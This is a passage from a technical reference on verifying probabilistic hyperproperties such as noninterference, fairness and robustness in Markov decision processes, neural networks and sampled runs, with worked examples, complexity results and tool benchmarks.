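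These properties stay decidable because they depend on the policies only through a few probabilities. Once the policies are fixed, an ordinary reachability calculation on the original model gives each probability separately, without self-composition. The undecidability proof for PHL used a formula that forces all runs of a policy to show the same letters, and relational properties can't express that.

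### From a comparison to a reward

The algorithm turns the weighted sum into an expected reward, which standard methods can minimise and maximise.

1. If one policy appears with two different starting states, give each start its own policy. This doesn't change the answer, because a policy with memory can remember where it started.
2. For each combination of start and policy, extend the state with a record of the targets that the run has already reached. With k targets, this "unfolding" creates up to 2ᵏ copies of the MDP.
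3. When a run first reaches a target, give it that target's coefficient as a reward. Each target pays at most once, so the expected total reward equals the weighted sum of probabilities.
4. Calculate the lowest and highest expected reward for each combination. Adding these up gives the lowest and highest values of the whole sum, v⁻ and v⁺.
5. Compare v⁻ and v⁺ with q.

If the sum must be within ε of q under every policy, both v⁻ and v⁺ must be within ε of q. If at least one policy must make the sum equal to q, then q only has to lie between v⁻ and v⁺. A policy can reach any value in that range by choosing at random, once at the start, between the minimising policy and the maximising one. If it chooses the minimising policy with probability λ, the sum is λv⁻ + (1 − λ)v⁺.

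The same ranges are enough to decide some statements that mix "all" and "some". For example, "whatever probability σ₁ achieves, some σ₂ achieves the same" is true exactly when the range for σ₁ lies inside the range for σ₂. Gerlach and colleagues leave open whether this works for any number of alternations between "all" and "some".

### A fair coin from biased tosses

Von Neumann's trick produces a fair result from a biased coin by tossing it twice, returning the first result if the two differ, and starting again if they are the same. If each toss gives 0 with probability p, the pairs 01 and 10 both have probability p(1 − p), so the result is fair whatever p is.

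Now suppose p can change from toss to toss, between 0.59 and 0.61. In the MDP, a policy picks p before each toss and may take earlier tosses into account. The reward is 1 for returning 0 and −1 for returning 1, so the expected reward is the probability of returning 0 minus the probability of returning 1.

To favour 0, the policy sets p to 0.61 for the first toss and 0.59 for the second. The pair 01 then has probability 0.61 · 0.41 = 0.2501, and 10 has probability 0.39 · 0.59 = 0.2301. With the remaining probability of 0.5198, the procedure starts again. The highest difference D therefore satisfies

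D = 0.02 + 0.5198 · D,

which gives D ≈ 0.042. By symmetry, the lowest is about −0.042. Exact fairness fails, but fairness within 0.1 holds for every policy, as Gerlach and colleagues confirmed with their tool. Even in the worst case, the procedure returns 0 with a probability between 0.479 and 0.521, which is much fairer than the coin itself.

They also tried a longer version, which makes 200 tosses per attempt and returns the first result if there are equally many zeros and ones. It is not fair even to within 0.1.

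### Harm for the two values of h

The learned policy's harm probabilities in the running example, 1/34 for h = 0 and 1/18 for h = 1, differ by about 0.026. To bound this difference over all policies that can see h, we give harm a reward of 1 when h = 1 and −1 when h = 0. A policy that acts at once when h = 1 and always checks when h = 0 has the highest difference, 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. The opposite policy has the lowest, −0.1. A bound of 0.05 on the size of the difference therefore holds for the learned policy but not for all policies, and retraining could make the difference almost four times as large.

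Mixing the two extreme policies can produce any difference between −0.1 and 0.1. For a difference of exactly 0.05, the agent can follow the first policy with probability 3/4 and the opposite one with probability 1/4. The harm probabilities are then 0.075 for h = 1 and 0.025 for h = 0. Deterministic memoryless policies can produce only differences of −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

The first step of the algorithm allows every policy to depend on its starting state. If the real policy has no access to h, its harm probability is the same for both values, but the algorithm reports a possible difference of 0.1. This upper bound is valid but can be loose. In seven robot mazes, Gerlach and colleagues checked whether one starting position gives at least as high a chance of success as another under every policy. This held in four mazes for deterministic memoryless policies, and in none for policies that can remember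 their starting position. A robot with memory can take a good route from one position and a bad route from the other, even where the routes share cells.

### Events that keep happening

A Büchi property, written G F T, requires a run to visit a target T infinitely often. Comparing the probabilities of such events can reveal faults that an ordinary reachability check misses.

Gerlach and colleagues use a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon as an example. Processes in a ring hold tokens. At each step, a policy selects a process that has a token, and that process passes it to its left or right neighbour at random. Tokens that meet merge. The usual requirement is that, with probability 1, only one token eventually remains. A faulty ring in which one process never passes on its token also meets this requirement, because the last token gets stuck there. A relational property exposes the fault by requiring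 each process to hold a token infinitely often with the same probability as its neighbour. In the faulty ring, that probability is 1 for the faulty process and 0 for its neighbour.

To check such a property, the algorithm first merges each maximal end component into one state, because a run almost surely ends up in some end component and stays there. It then adds a final state for each set of targets that a policy can visit infinitely often while visiting the others only finitely often. Choosing a final state represents following that pattern forever. This reduces the problem to checking a relational reachability property.

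### When the check is efficient

For a formula with m probabilities, the reachability algorithm takes time polynomial in 2ᵐ times the size of the MDP. The exponential factor comes from recording which targets have been visited. It disappears if the number of different targets is fixed, all targets are final states, or each probability has its own policy. Comparing the probability of harm from two starting states therefore takes polynomial time.

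With many targets, the problem is PSPACE-hard because it includes deciding whether one policy can reach all m targets with probability 1, or equivalently, whether the m probabilities can add up to m. Such a policy may have to remember which targets it still has to visit. A policy that must visit all of them infinitely often doesn't need this record, and deciding whether a policy can do so with probability 1 takes polynomial time.

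| Property | Policies with memory and randomness | Deterministic memoryless policies |
|---|---|---|
| Two reachability probabilities are equal | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| One is at least the other, each with its own policy | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Weighted sum, many targets to reach | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | NP-complete |
| Weighted sum, many targets to visit infinitely often | NP-complete | NP-complete |

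Equality is harder for deterministic memoryless policies because their probabilities can be isolated points instead of an interval. The proof by Gerlach and colleagues uses the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a graph has a path that visits every vertex exactly once. In their MDP, the policy chooses the next vertex or stops, and the run survives each move with probability 1/2. A policy that visits k vertices and then stops succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Without memory or randomness, the policy can't leave a loop, so a successful run never visits a vertex twice. In a graph with n vertices, the policy therefore succeeds with probability exactly 2⁻ⁿ only if it follows a Hamiltonian path.

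Allowing memory and randomness makes this problem easier, whereas it makes checking full HyperPCTL undecidable.

A security requirement often combines many comparisons, such as one for each value that an attacker might observe. A verifier can check each comparison separately if the requirement must hold for all policies, but separate checks aren't enough if a single policy has to satisfy all the comparisons at once. Gerlach and colleagues also give an algorithm for this second case, but had not yet added it to their tool.

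### Speed compared with general tools

Gerlach and colleagues built their tool on Storm and compared it with two tools for HyperPCTL. HyperProb translates the problem into constraints for the solver Z3, as the prototype by Ábrahám and colleagues does. HyperPAYNT uses a method from *Deductive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2023), which represents families of policies symbolically and searches them by refining an abstraction. Both of these tools consider only deterministic memoryless policies. All three tools ran with a one-hour time limit on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

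| Task | States | New tool | HyperPAYNT | HyperProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leak, 4-bit key | 423 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 51 min |
| Timing leak, 8-bit key | 13,039 | under 1 s | 21 s | out of memory |
| Timing leak, 14-bit key | 1,425,379 | 9 min | over 1 h | out of memory |
| Two threads, secrets 20 and 5,000 | 60,012 | under 1 s | 18 min | out of memory |
| Coin, 200 tosses per attempt | 39,803 | 11 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |
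| Robot and janitor, 200 × 200 grid | 7,979,603 | 53 s | over 1 h | not supported |
| Token ring, 20 processes | 1,048,575 | 9 min | not supported | out of memory |

The tools solve slightly different problems in the timing and thread tasks because they consider different policies. The new tool is still faster when the problems are equivalent. In a version of the timing task with a separate policy for each secret, restricting the policies cannot change the answer. On that version with the 8-bit key, HyperPAYNT took 115 seconds and the new tool took less than one second.

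Building the model is now the bottleneck for the security tasks. For the 14-bit key, the check took less than a second of the nine minutes. With a 16-bit key, the model has about 6.5 million states, and the run exceeded the time limit.

The timing results are for a single comparison, between two keys at one value of the attacker's counter. That comparison failed, so the full requirement fails too. Proving the requirement would mean checking every pair of keys at every counter value. One maximisation and one minimisation per counter value give the extremes over all keys, so the pairs don't have to be checked one by one.

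### Equal harm probabilities can hide a leak

A small difference in harm does not establish noninterference. Under the learned policy, seeing "act" as the first action still raises an observer's probability that h = 1 from 1/2 to 2/3.

Even when the harm probabilities are exactly equal, an observer may learn h. Suppose that when h = 0, the agent acts at the first step with probability 0.2 and otherwise always checks. When h = 1, it checks first and acts only if it returns to "ready". The harm probability is 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02 in both cases, but an observer who sees "act" as the first action knows that h = 0.

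A verifier can compare the probabilities of longer and longer action sequences, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. For a fixed policy, linear algebra avoids this growth. Each sequence of observations has a vector with one entry per state, which is the probability that a run from that state begins with the sequence. Adding an observation to the front of the sequence multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix. In a chain with N states, at most N of these vectors are linearly independent, and every other vector is a weighted sum of them. If two starting states have equal entries in those independent vectors, they therefore have equal probabilities for every sequence.

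In the running example, the list for the sequence "act" already has 0.25 for h = 0 and 0.5 for h = 1, so the learned policy fails. Kiefer and Tang (2020) trace this polynomial-time method to work by Schützenberger in *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes*. The method checks initial-state noninterference without building pairs of states, but a secret that arrives during the run still requires Gray's history-based condition.

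Kiefer and Tang also study MDPs, for which an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two starts look the same to an observer under every memoryless policy. Deciding whether some memoryless policy makes them look the same is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. If policies can use memory, the second problem can become undecidable. Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi (2015) proved in *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* that no algorithm can decide whether some policy gives an MDP the same observation probabilities as a given Markov chain.

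## Hyperproperties of neural networks and training for them

A neural policy computes each action from its current inputs, so the simplest place to look for a leak is a single decision. If changing only the private bit h changes the network's output, the decision depends on h. Showing this dependence takes two evaluations of the same network, so independence from h is a hyperproperty, where a "run" is one pass from input to output.

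### Comparing two inputs

Three common requirements on networks have this form. Each covers all pairs of inputs x and x′ that the network might receive.

- **Global robustness:** if x and x′ differ by at most ε in every coordinate, the network makes the same decision.
- **Global fairness:** if x and x′ differ only in a protected attribute such as gender, the network makes the same decision.
- **Global monotonicity:** if x′ is higher than x in one chosen coordinate and otherwise equal, a chosen output is not higher. For example, a higher risk reading must not raise the score for "act".

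Fairness is noninterference for a single decision, with the protected attribute as the high input h. "Decision" usually means the output with the highest score, which makes the requirement too weak for a policy that chooses at random. For example, if a policy acts with probability 0.25 when h = 0 and 0.45 when h = 1, "check" is its most likely action in both cases, but how often it acts still reveals something about h. For such policies, the requirement has to compare the action probabilities.

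Ordinary network verifiers check one network over one region of inputs. *CertiFair* (2022) fit fairness into this format by joining two copies of the network, which is self-composition again. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) generalised the construction by adding two small hand-built networks around the copies. The first generates the inputs to compare. For robustness, it takes an input x and a shift of at most ε per coordinate, and outputs x and the shifted x. The second turns the copies' outputs y and y′ into a number that is negative exactly when the requirement fails. If no score may change by more than δ, that number is δ minus the largest absolute difference between corresponding scores in y and y′. ReLU neurons can compute both networks' functions exactly, because max(a, b) = relu(a − b) + b. The result is a single network,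 and the verifier only has to check whether its output can be negative.

Boetius and Leue call this kind of fairness overly simplistic because a network satisfies it trivially if it never receives the protected attribute. Other inputs may still act as proxies for the attribute, just as noninterference allows inferences from public data.

### Inputs near a decision boundary

No useful classifier with continuous inputs satisfies global robustness as stated above. Any two inputs can be joined by a chain of steps smaller than ε. If no step may change the decision, the network must give every input the same decision.

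*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by exempting uncertain decisions. Its requirement applies to a pair only if the network's confidence at x, defined as its highest softmax probability, is above a threshold κ. A chain can therefore change class while passing through low-confidence inputs.

The method replaces softmax with a piecewise-linear approximation because the verifier, Marabou, can't handle exponentials. The bound on the approximation's error is 0.01 for two classes but 0.34 for five. Proving robustness for confidences above 0.9 with five classes therefore requires proving it for approximate confidences above 0.56. This stronger claim is much harder to prove and may be false.

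The experiments covered four networks with up to 50 neurons. For one that rates credit risk, the program proved in 10 to 12 seconds per attribute that neither gender nor age alone changes a decision made with confidence above 0.5. That covers practically every decision, because the network has only two classes to choose from. For a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the program took 26 seconds to find a case in which changing ethnicity flipped a decision made with confidence above 0.99. Proving that this never happens above 0.999 took almost three hours. That proof may cover few real cases, because the network is right 74% of the time and, if well calibrated, would rarely be so confident.

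### From tens of neurons to hundreds

Boetius and Leue recall that verifying global robustness was infeasible with the tools of 2017. The newest tool, TwoSafe, handles hundreds of neurons. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues designed it (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026) to track both the range of values in each copy of the network and the difference between the two copies through every layer. For example, if a neuron's sum lies between −1 and 1 in both copies, its outputs lie between 0 and 1, so from the ranges alone they could differ by 1. But if the sums differ by at most 0.2, the outputs also differ by at most 0.2.

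When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem, which takes care when two inputs are involved. With one input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, giving both copies either the lower half or the upper half would miss the pair 0.45 and 0.55. TwoSafe instead writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

with a, b and c between −1 and 1. This describes exactly the pairs that differ by at most 0.1. Splitting the range of a at 0 gives the overlapping intervals from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, so no pair is lost.

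The 2026 paper also introduces a weaker requirement, which forbids a change of class only if the network is confident about both inputs. It suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved this requirement. The thresholds tested ranged from 0.6 to 0.99, and each run was limited to two hours.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | ε | Confident about x | Confident about both |
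|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (112 min) | 0.6 (115 min) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

On the three larger networks, the 2024 tool ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples. The activity network is the largest but among the fastest to verify, perhaps because its developers trained it with a form of regularisation known to make verification easier. The permitted changes are also small, since most inputs range from −1 to 1 or from −0.5 to 0.5. For the aircraft network, the only policy in the table, the proof covers only a box in which three of the five inputs vary by at most 0.08.

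Another option is to choose an architecture that is easier to verify. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes the fairness and robustness of networks made of logic gates as a Boolean satisfiability problem.

### Certificates on pairs of states

Two runs that start within ε of each other can drift further apart, and a robustness proof for single decisions then no longer applies to them. For systems with continuous states, a barrier certificate can cover every step at once. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates*, extend such certificates to HyperLTL with a function B on pairs of states that meets three conditions:

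- B ≤ 0 for every pair in which the two runs may start.
- B > 0 for every pair that the runs must never reach.
- B does not rise when both runs take a step.

Opacity requires every run that starts in a secret state to have a matching run that starts in a non-secret state and looks the same to an observer. Suppose a vehicle's position follows xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + wₜ, where w is an unpredictable disturbance, and the observer can't distinguish positions that differ by at most 0.1. Suppose every secret starting position also has a non-secret one within 0.1 of it. Let B(x, x′) = |x − x′| − 0.1, where x and x′ are the positions in the two runs. Opacity requires only one matching run, so we can choose a second run with the same disturbances as the first. The distance between the runs then shrinks by a tenth at each step, so B starts at or below zero and never rises, and the observer can never tell the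 runs apart.

For more complex formulas, Anand and colleagues build an automaton that accepts violations and use certificates to rule out its paths to acceptance. The method is sound but can fail to find a certificate for a property that holds, and the general problem is undecidable. Their automated search handles systems described by polynomials, and they demonstrated it on two physical case studies, one on opacity and one on robustness to the starting state. Working with pairs of states doubles the number of variables, which makes the search much larger. A degree-four polynomial has up to 210 coefficients in six variables, but up to 1,820 in twelve.

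*Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds probabilities and a fixed time limit. Its version of opacity requires that, with probability at least p, the system produces a run for which a matching non-secret run exists. Like generalized noninterference, this condition requires only that the matching run be possible, however unlikely, so the learned policy in the running example would pass the analogous test for h with p = 1.

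### Trained policies in closed loop

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a verification of noninterference or opacity for a trained neural policy acting in its environment. Cui and colleagues treat systems without control inputs. A fixed policy could in principle become part of such a system's dynamics, but the certificate would then have to account for the network. Marzari and colleagues' survey lists safety, robustness and reachability among the properties to verify in learned policies, and its overview of existing tools has columns for robustness and safety but none for information flow. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether opacity can serve as a verifiable notion of confidentiality for interactive AI systems.

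The closest recent work addresses related but different problems. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) train a policy to keep an observer as uncertain as possible about a secret while still doing its task. They show that policies with finite memory can hide more than memoryless ones, but do not verify a given network. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) studies how much harder it is to certify a bound on a model's leak probability for every prompt in a stated set than to find one prompt that leaks. It covers a model's response to a prompt, but not a policy whose actions change what it observes next.

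For small finite environments, COOL-MC and the polynomial-time methods for comparing observation probabilities already provide the necessary parts.

### Training for a hyperproperty

Developers can also use a hyperproperty as a training objective. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains several policies together so that their runs satisfy a HyperLTL formula, without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. In one task, a firefighter and a medic move around a three-by-three grid with three fires and two victims. For every run of the firefighter, there must be a run of the medic such that the firefighter reaches every fire, the medic reaches both victims, the two stay within two cells of each other, and the medic never enters a burning cell.

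1. **Remove "there is".** A Skolem function f replaces the phrase "for every run r there is a run r′" by computing the second run as r′ = f(r). In HypRL, f becomes a policy for the medic that takes the firefighter's run so far into account.
2. **Turn the formula into a score.** A condition of the form "quantity < c" scores c minus the quantity, and "not" reverses the sign. "And" and "always" take the minimum, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum.
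3. **Train.** A standard reinforcement learning algorithm receives the score of the run so far as its reward.

For two robots that must reach their goals without colliding, the score for staying apart is their distance minus 1, and the score for reaching a goal is 1 minus the distance to it. If the robots are 3, 2 and 4 cells apart in three successive steps, "always apart" scores min(2, 1, 3) = 1. If one robot is 2, 1 and 0 cells from its goal in those steps, "eventually at the goal" scores max(−1, 0, 1) = 1. Hsu and colleagues wrote these scoring functions by hand for each task.

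The experiments on this task used four maps. They compared HypRL with the same learning algorithm (CQ-learning) using a hand-designed reward, and with a shield that blocks unsafe actions. The table gives averages after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | Plain: steps, collisions | Shield: steps, collisions | HypRL: steps, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0, 0.19 | 17.4, 0 | 7.6, 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5, 0.28 | 75.2, 0 | 11.9, 0.53 |
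| SUNY | 12.0, 0.01 | 11.5, 0 | 12.5, 0 |
| MIT | 41.3, 0.20 | 33.5, 0 | 23.2, 0 |

HypRL needed far fewer steps on three maps. On two of those, it collided somewhat more often than plain learning, though the difference is within statistical error. Only the shield prevented collisions on every map.

In the wildfire task, the medic reached both victims after 144 steps on average with HypRL and 787 with a hand-designed reward. On a five-by-five grid, HypRL took about 8,058 steps, while the baseline did not succeed within 10,000. HypRL also collected several times as much treasure in a diving game and found more solutions to instances of Post's correspondence problem, but none of these tasks involves keeping information secret.

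### Why training is not a proof

Hsu and colleagues prove that optimal policies for their score also maximise the chance of satisfying the formula. This guarantee applies to a trained policy only if training finds the optimum, which it often does not. On the small wildfire grid, for example, a rescue is possible in fewer than ten steps, but the trained policies took 144.

Policies can also have a higher average score but a lower chance of success, much as an average reward does not enforce a harm bound. Suppose one pair of policies keeps the robots six cells apart in 80% of runs and lets them collide in the rest. Its average score for keeping them apart is 0.8 · 5 − 0.2 · 1 = 3.8. A pair that always keeps them two cells apart scores only 1, although the robots never collide. Even policies that maximise the chance of success might succeed only half the time.

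"For every run" also has a weaker meaning in HypRL than in verification. Under the verification meaning, the wildfire formula is false, because a firefighter who never moves reaches no fires, whatever the medic does. In HypRL, the phrase covers only the runs of a firefighter policy that it trains to cooperate. The weaker meaning suits teamwork but not security, where the guarantee must cover every secret and every attacker.

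To check the trained policies separately, a verifier would fix them and obtain a model of the environment with known transition probabilities. In the wildfire task, a joint state consists of both agents' positions and the status of the fires and victims, so the small grid has at most 9 · 9 · 2³ · 2² = 2,592 joint states. The requirement then becomes an ordinary LTL formula about one joint run, and a tool such as Storm can calculate the exact probability that it holds. To show that the medic can cope with other firefighters, the verifier would leave the firefighter's moves unspecified and calculate the medic's lowest chance of success over all firefighters who put out the fires. For a secrecy requirement, it would have to compare the observation probabilities for every pair of secrets.

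## What sampled runs can establish

Every method so far needs a model of the environment, either a list of transitions or a set of equations. Developers often have only a simulator or a test copy of the real system, where they can run the agent and record what happens. Statistical model checking tests a property on these runs and reports the result with a stated confidence. It needs no list of states, and the number of runs depends on the required precision and confidence, not on the size of the system. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on the number of people polled, not on the country's population. Developers can also estimate a Markov chain from logged runs and check the property on that chain. The next section covers this approach for language-model agents.

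### The number of runs for a bound

Take the bound P(F harm) ≤ 0.05 and the learned policy with h = 0. Its harm probability is 1/34, but the tester doesn't know this. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of harmful runs among n independent runs falls short of the true probability by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = ln 20 / (2ε²).

The gap between 1/34 and 0.05 is about 0.0206, so n is about 3,500. If one in 34 of these runs ends in harm, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the harm probability is below 0.05. But in about half of all tests, the observed share will be higher than 1/34 by chance, and 3,500 runs will be too few. For the policy to pass 95% of the time, the tester needs about 5,300 runs.

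The 95% describes the test procedure, which passes a policy that breaks the bound at most 5% of the time. If a developer tests 20 versions of a policy, all with a harm probability just above 0.05, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but doubles the number of runs each test needs.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary here because it ignores how little the results vary when the probability is close to 0. The Clopper–Pearson method calculates exactly how likely each count of harmful runs is. In the example, 340 runs with 10 harmful ones are enough, because a policy with a harm probability of 0.05 would produce ten or fewer harmful runs with probability only 0.045. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns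 and colleagues, 2024) recommends this method. To estimate any probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval.

Many tools use the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which can be badly wrong for rare events. With h = 0, the first 20 runs are all harmless with probability 0.55. The textbook interval then contains only zero, which implies that harm never happens. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 tools. Five of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs used a method with a proven guarantee for that case. When the tool sets the number, only two of ten did.

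### Stopping early

Budde and colleagues show that sampling until the interval is narrow enough breaks the guarantee, even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, because each look at the data is another chance to stop on a misleading result.

The sequential probability ratio test allows early stopping without this problem. The tester first picks two probabilities to tell apart, for example 0.03 and 0.05. A score starts at 0 and tracks how much better one of them explains the runs so far:

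- a harmful run adds ln(0.05/0.03), or about 0.51;
- a harmless run subtracts ln(0.97/0.95), or about 0.021.

The policy fails if the score reaches ln 19, or about 2.94, and passes if it reaches −2.94. A policy with a harm probability of 0.05 or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing, and one with 0.03 or less has at most about a 5% chance of failing. For the learned policy with h = 0, the test takes about 500 runs on average. An exact test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs roughly 950.

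The range between the two probabilities is the indifference region, where the test may give either answer. In this example, every policy in the region meets the bound, so the only risk is rejecting an acceptable policy. If the tester instead centres the region on 0.05, a policy slightly above the bound may pass. The test gives a verdict but doesn't estimate the probability.

### Rare harm

For very small failure probabilities, the best possible evidence is a long series of runs without a failure. If the failure probability is one in a million or more, n runs all succeed with probability at most (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. This bound falls to 0.05 when n is about three million, so that many runs without a failure establish with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million. At one run per second, they take 35 days. Reaching the same conclusion with Hoeffding's inequality would require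 1.5 trillion runs.

A policy that meets the bound can still fail this test. If its true failure probability is one in two million, half the bound, there is a 0.78 probability that at least one of the three million runs fails. The tester then needs a test that uses more runs and allows some failures.

Rare-event methods can reduce the number of runs, but they require more than starting the system and watching it. Importance splitting divides the path to a failure into levels, such as shrinking distances between a car and an obstacle. It estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next and multiplies the results. Suppose there are six levels, and a run at any level reaches the next one with probability 1/10. With 1,000 partial runs per level, or 6,000 in all, the estimate is typically within about a quarter of the true value of one in a million. Plain sampling needs about 19 million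 full runs for the same accuracy.

Importance splitting requires the tester to save the system's state when a run reaches a level and restart from there. It also needs a function that ranks states by how likely they are to lead to the rare event, as *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) explains. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) says that efficiency depends strongly on where the levels are placed.

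Importance sampling changes the system's probabilities to make failures common, then weights each run to correct for the change. The tester must therefore know the original probabilities and be able to alter them. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) warns that the error of such estimates is hard to bound unless the altered model is known to be perfect for the purpose. If the tester has a complete model, exhaustive checking is an alternative. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* points out that exhaustive checking is no harder when an event is rare, although the number of states may be a problem.

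### Properties without a time limit

A finite run can show that harm occurred, but it may not show that harm never will. A system that has alternated between two states for a long time may be stuck there, or it may have an exit it hasn't taken yet. In an example by Daca and colleagues, one undetected exit changes the probability of eventually reaching a target from 0.5 to 1, however unlikely the exit is at each step.

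The method requires a lower bound on the system's transition probabilities. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, a run that visits a state 500 times has at most a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of missing a given exit from it. If the run finds no exit, the sampler can end it and treat the system as stuck. Because a run can pass through several sets of states that look like traps, the method requires more visits each time it finds a new one. Earlier methods also needed the number of states, the whole transition graph, or a quantity that is as hard to compute as the answer itself.

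The lower limit can be a problem for learned policies, because softmax may give an action a probability of only one in a million. Ruling out an exit that rare with 99% confidence takes 4.6 million visits. The sampler must also recognise and store the states it has seen, which can use as much memory as listing every state in the model. Neither problem arises in the running example if the tester knows that "done" and "harm" are final. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to put a time limit into the property.

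### Probabilities inside probabilities

Checking nested formulas by sampling takes many runs. One example is P(G (P(X harm) ≤ 0.03)) ≥ 0.9, from the start of this reference. To decide whether the part after G holds throughout a sampled run, the tester needs to know the chance of harm at the next step from every state the run visits. The run doesn't show that chance, so the tester must estimate it by restarting the system many times from each of those states.

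For h = 0, the chance from "ready" is 0.025. Using Hoeffding's inequality to show that it is below 0.03 with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 one-step runs. The outer result also depends on all the inner answers, so their chances of error add up. If the outer test involves 1,000 inner tests, and the chance that any of them is wrong must be at most 2.5%, each inner test takes about 212,000 one-step runs, for a total of 212 million. A tester who recognises a repeated state can reuse the earlier answer, but states rarely repeat when variables are continuous.

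### Sampling several runs at once

Hyperproperties fit this approach well, because the tester can simply draw runs in pairs. This avoids building the product of the system with itself.

Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, introduce the logic HyperPCTL* for this purpose. Its formulas name random runs instead of starting states. For example,

P^(r₁, r₂)(r₁ and r₂ show the same actions) > 0.4

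means that two independent runs look the same with probability above 0.4. The checker draws pairs of runs, records for each pair whether the condition holds, and applies the sequential test. HyperPCTL* can express everything that HyperPCTL can on Markov chains, and it also allows more nesting of temporal operators.

A formula that compares two probabilities needs an extension of the test. The two observed frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a square, and the formula is true in one region of the square and false in the rest. The extended test uses a band along the border between the true and false parts as its indifference region. It then compares how well the data fit the two points on opposite sides of the band that are hardest to tell apart.

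Wang and colleagues tested four systems on a laptop, with a permitted error of 1% in each direction. The ranges come from different settings.

| System | Result | Runs or tuples of runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login of a chat server | Timing reveals information about the key | 370 to 6,200 | 0.5 to 11 |
| 100 concurrent threads | Output reveals information about the secret | 650 to 6,600 | 0.5 to 7 |
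| Anonymity protocol with 1,000 participants | Probabilities equal within 0.05 to 0.2 | 280 to 1,100 | 0.7 to 3 |
| Cache with random replacement, longer time window | Performance requirement met | 600 to 11,000 | 1.5 to 29 |

The model of the anonymity protocol has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, too many for any exhaustive tool to list. In 100 repetitions per setting, the lowest rate of correct answers was 98%, for this protocol with the tightest tolerance.

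### Why samples cannot confirm equality

Samples can refute the claim that two probabilities are equal. The learned policy chooses "act" first with probability 0.25 for one value of h and 0.5 for the other, and by Hoeffding's inequality, about 120 runs for each value typically suffice to show a difference. The harm probabilities, 1/34 and 1/18, are closer together, so they take about 11,000 runs each.

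No number of samples can confirm equality, because a small enough difference would produce practically the same data. Wang and colleagues likewise note that without an indifference region, the two hypotheses in their test become identical. Their noninterference formulas therefore require only that two probabilities differ by at most a tolerance. If the two probabilities are equal, showing that they differ by at most 0.01 takes about 74,000 runs for each, and a tolerance of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many.

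A property with a tolerance is weaker than noninterference, and the difference matters when a secret stays the same over many requests. An agent that acts first with probability 0.25 for h = 0 and 0.26 for h = 1 is within a tolerance of 0.01, but an observer who sees the first action of 10,000 requests can guess h correctly with probability about 0.87. The need for a tolerance comes from sampling, since the linear-algebra method can settle exact equality for a fixed policy in a known finite model.

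The wording of a formula can also make a difference look smaller than it is. In the thread example, the program sets its secret to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the formula compares the probabilities of "if the secret is 0, the output is 0" and "if the secret is 1, the output is 0". Runs with the other secret satisfy each condition automatically, so these two probabilities differ by only half as much as the probabilities of output 0 given each secret. A tolerance of 0.05 in the formula therefore permits a real difference of 0.1.

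### Averages and worst cases

Formulas in Quantitative Hyper-Logic (QHL), by Ahmadian and Torfah, have numerical values instead of being true or false. QHL replaces "for all runs" and "there is a run" with an average (E), a maximum (MAX) or a minimum (MIN) over runs. The older quantifiers are special cases, because if a condition has the value 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, it holds for all runs when the minimum is 1 and for at least one run when the maximum is 1.

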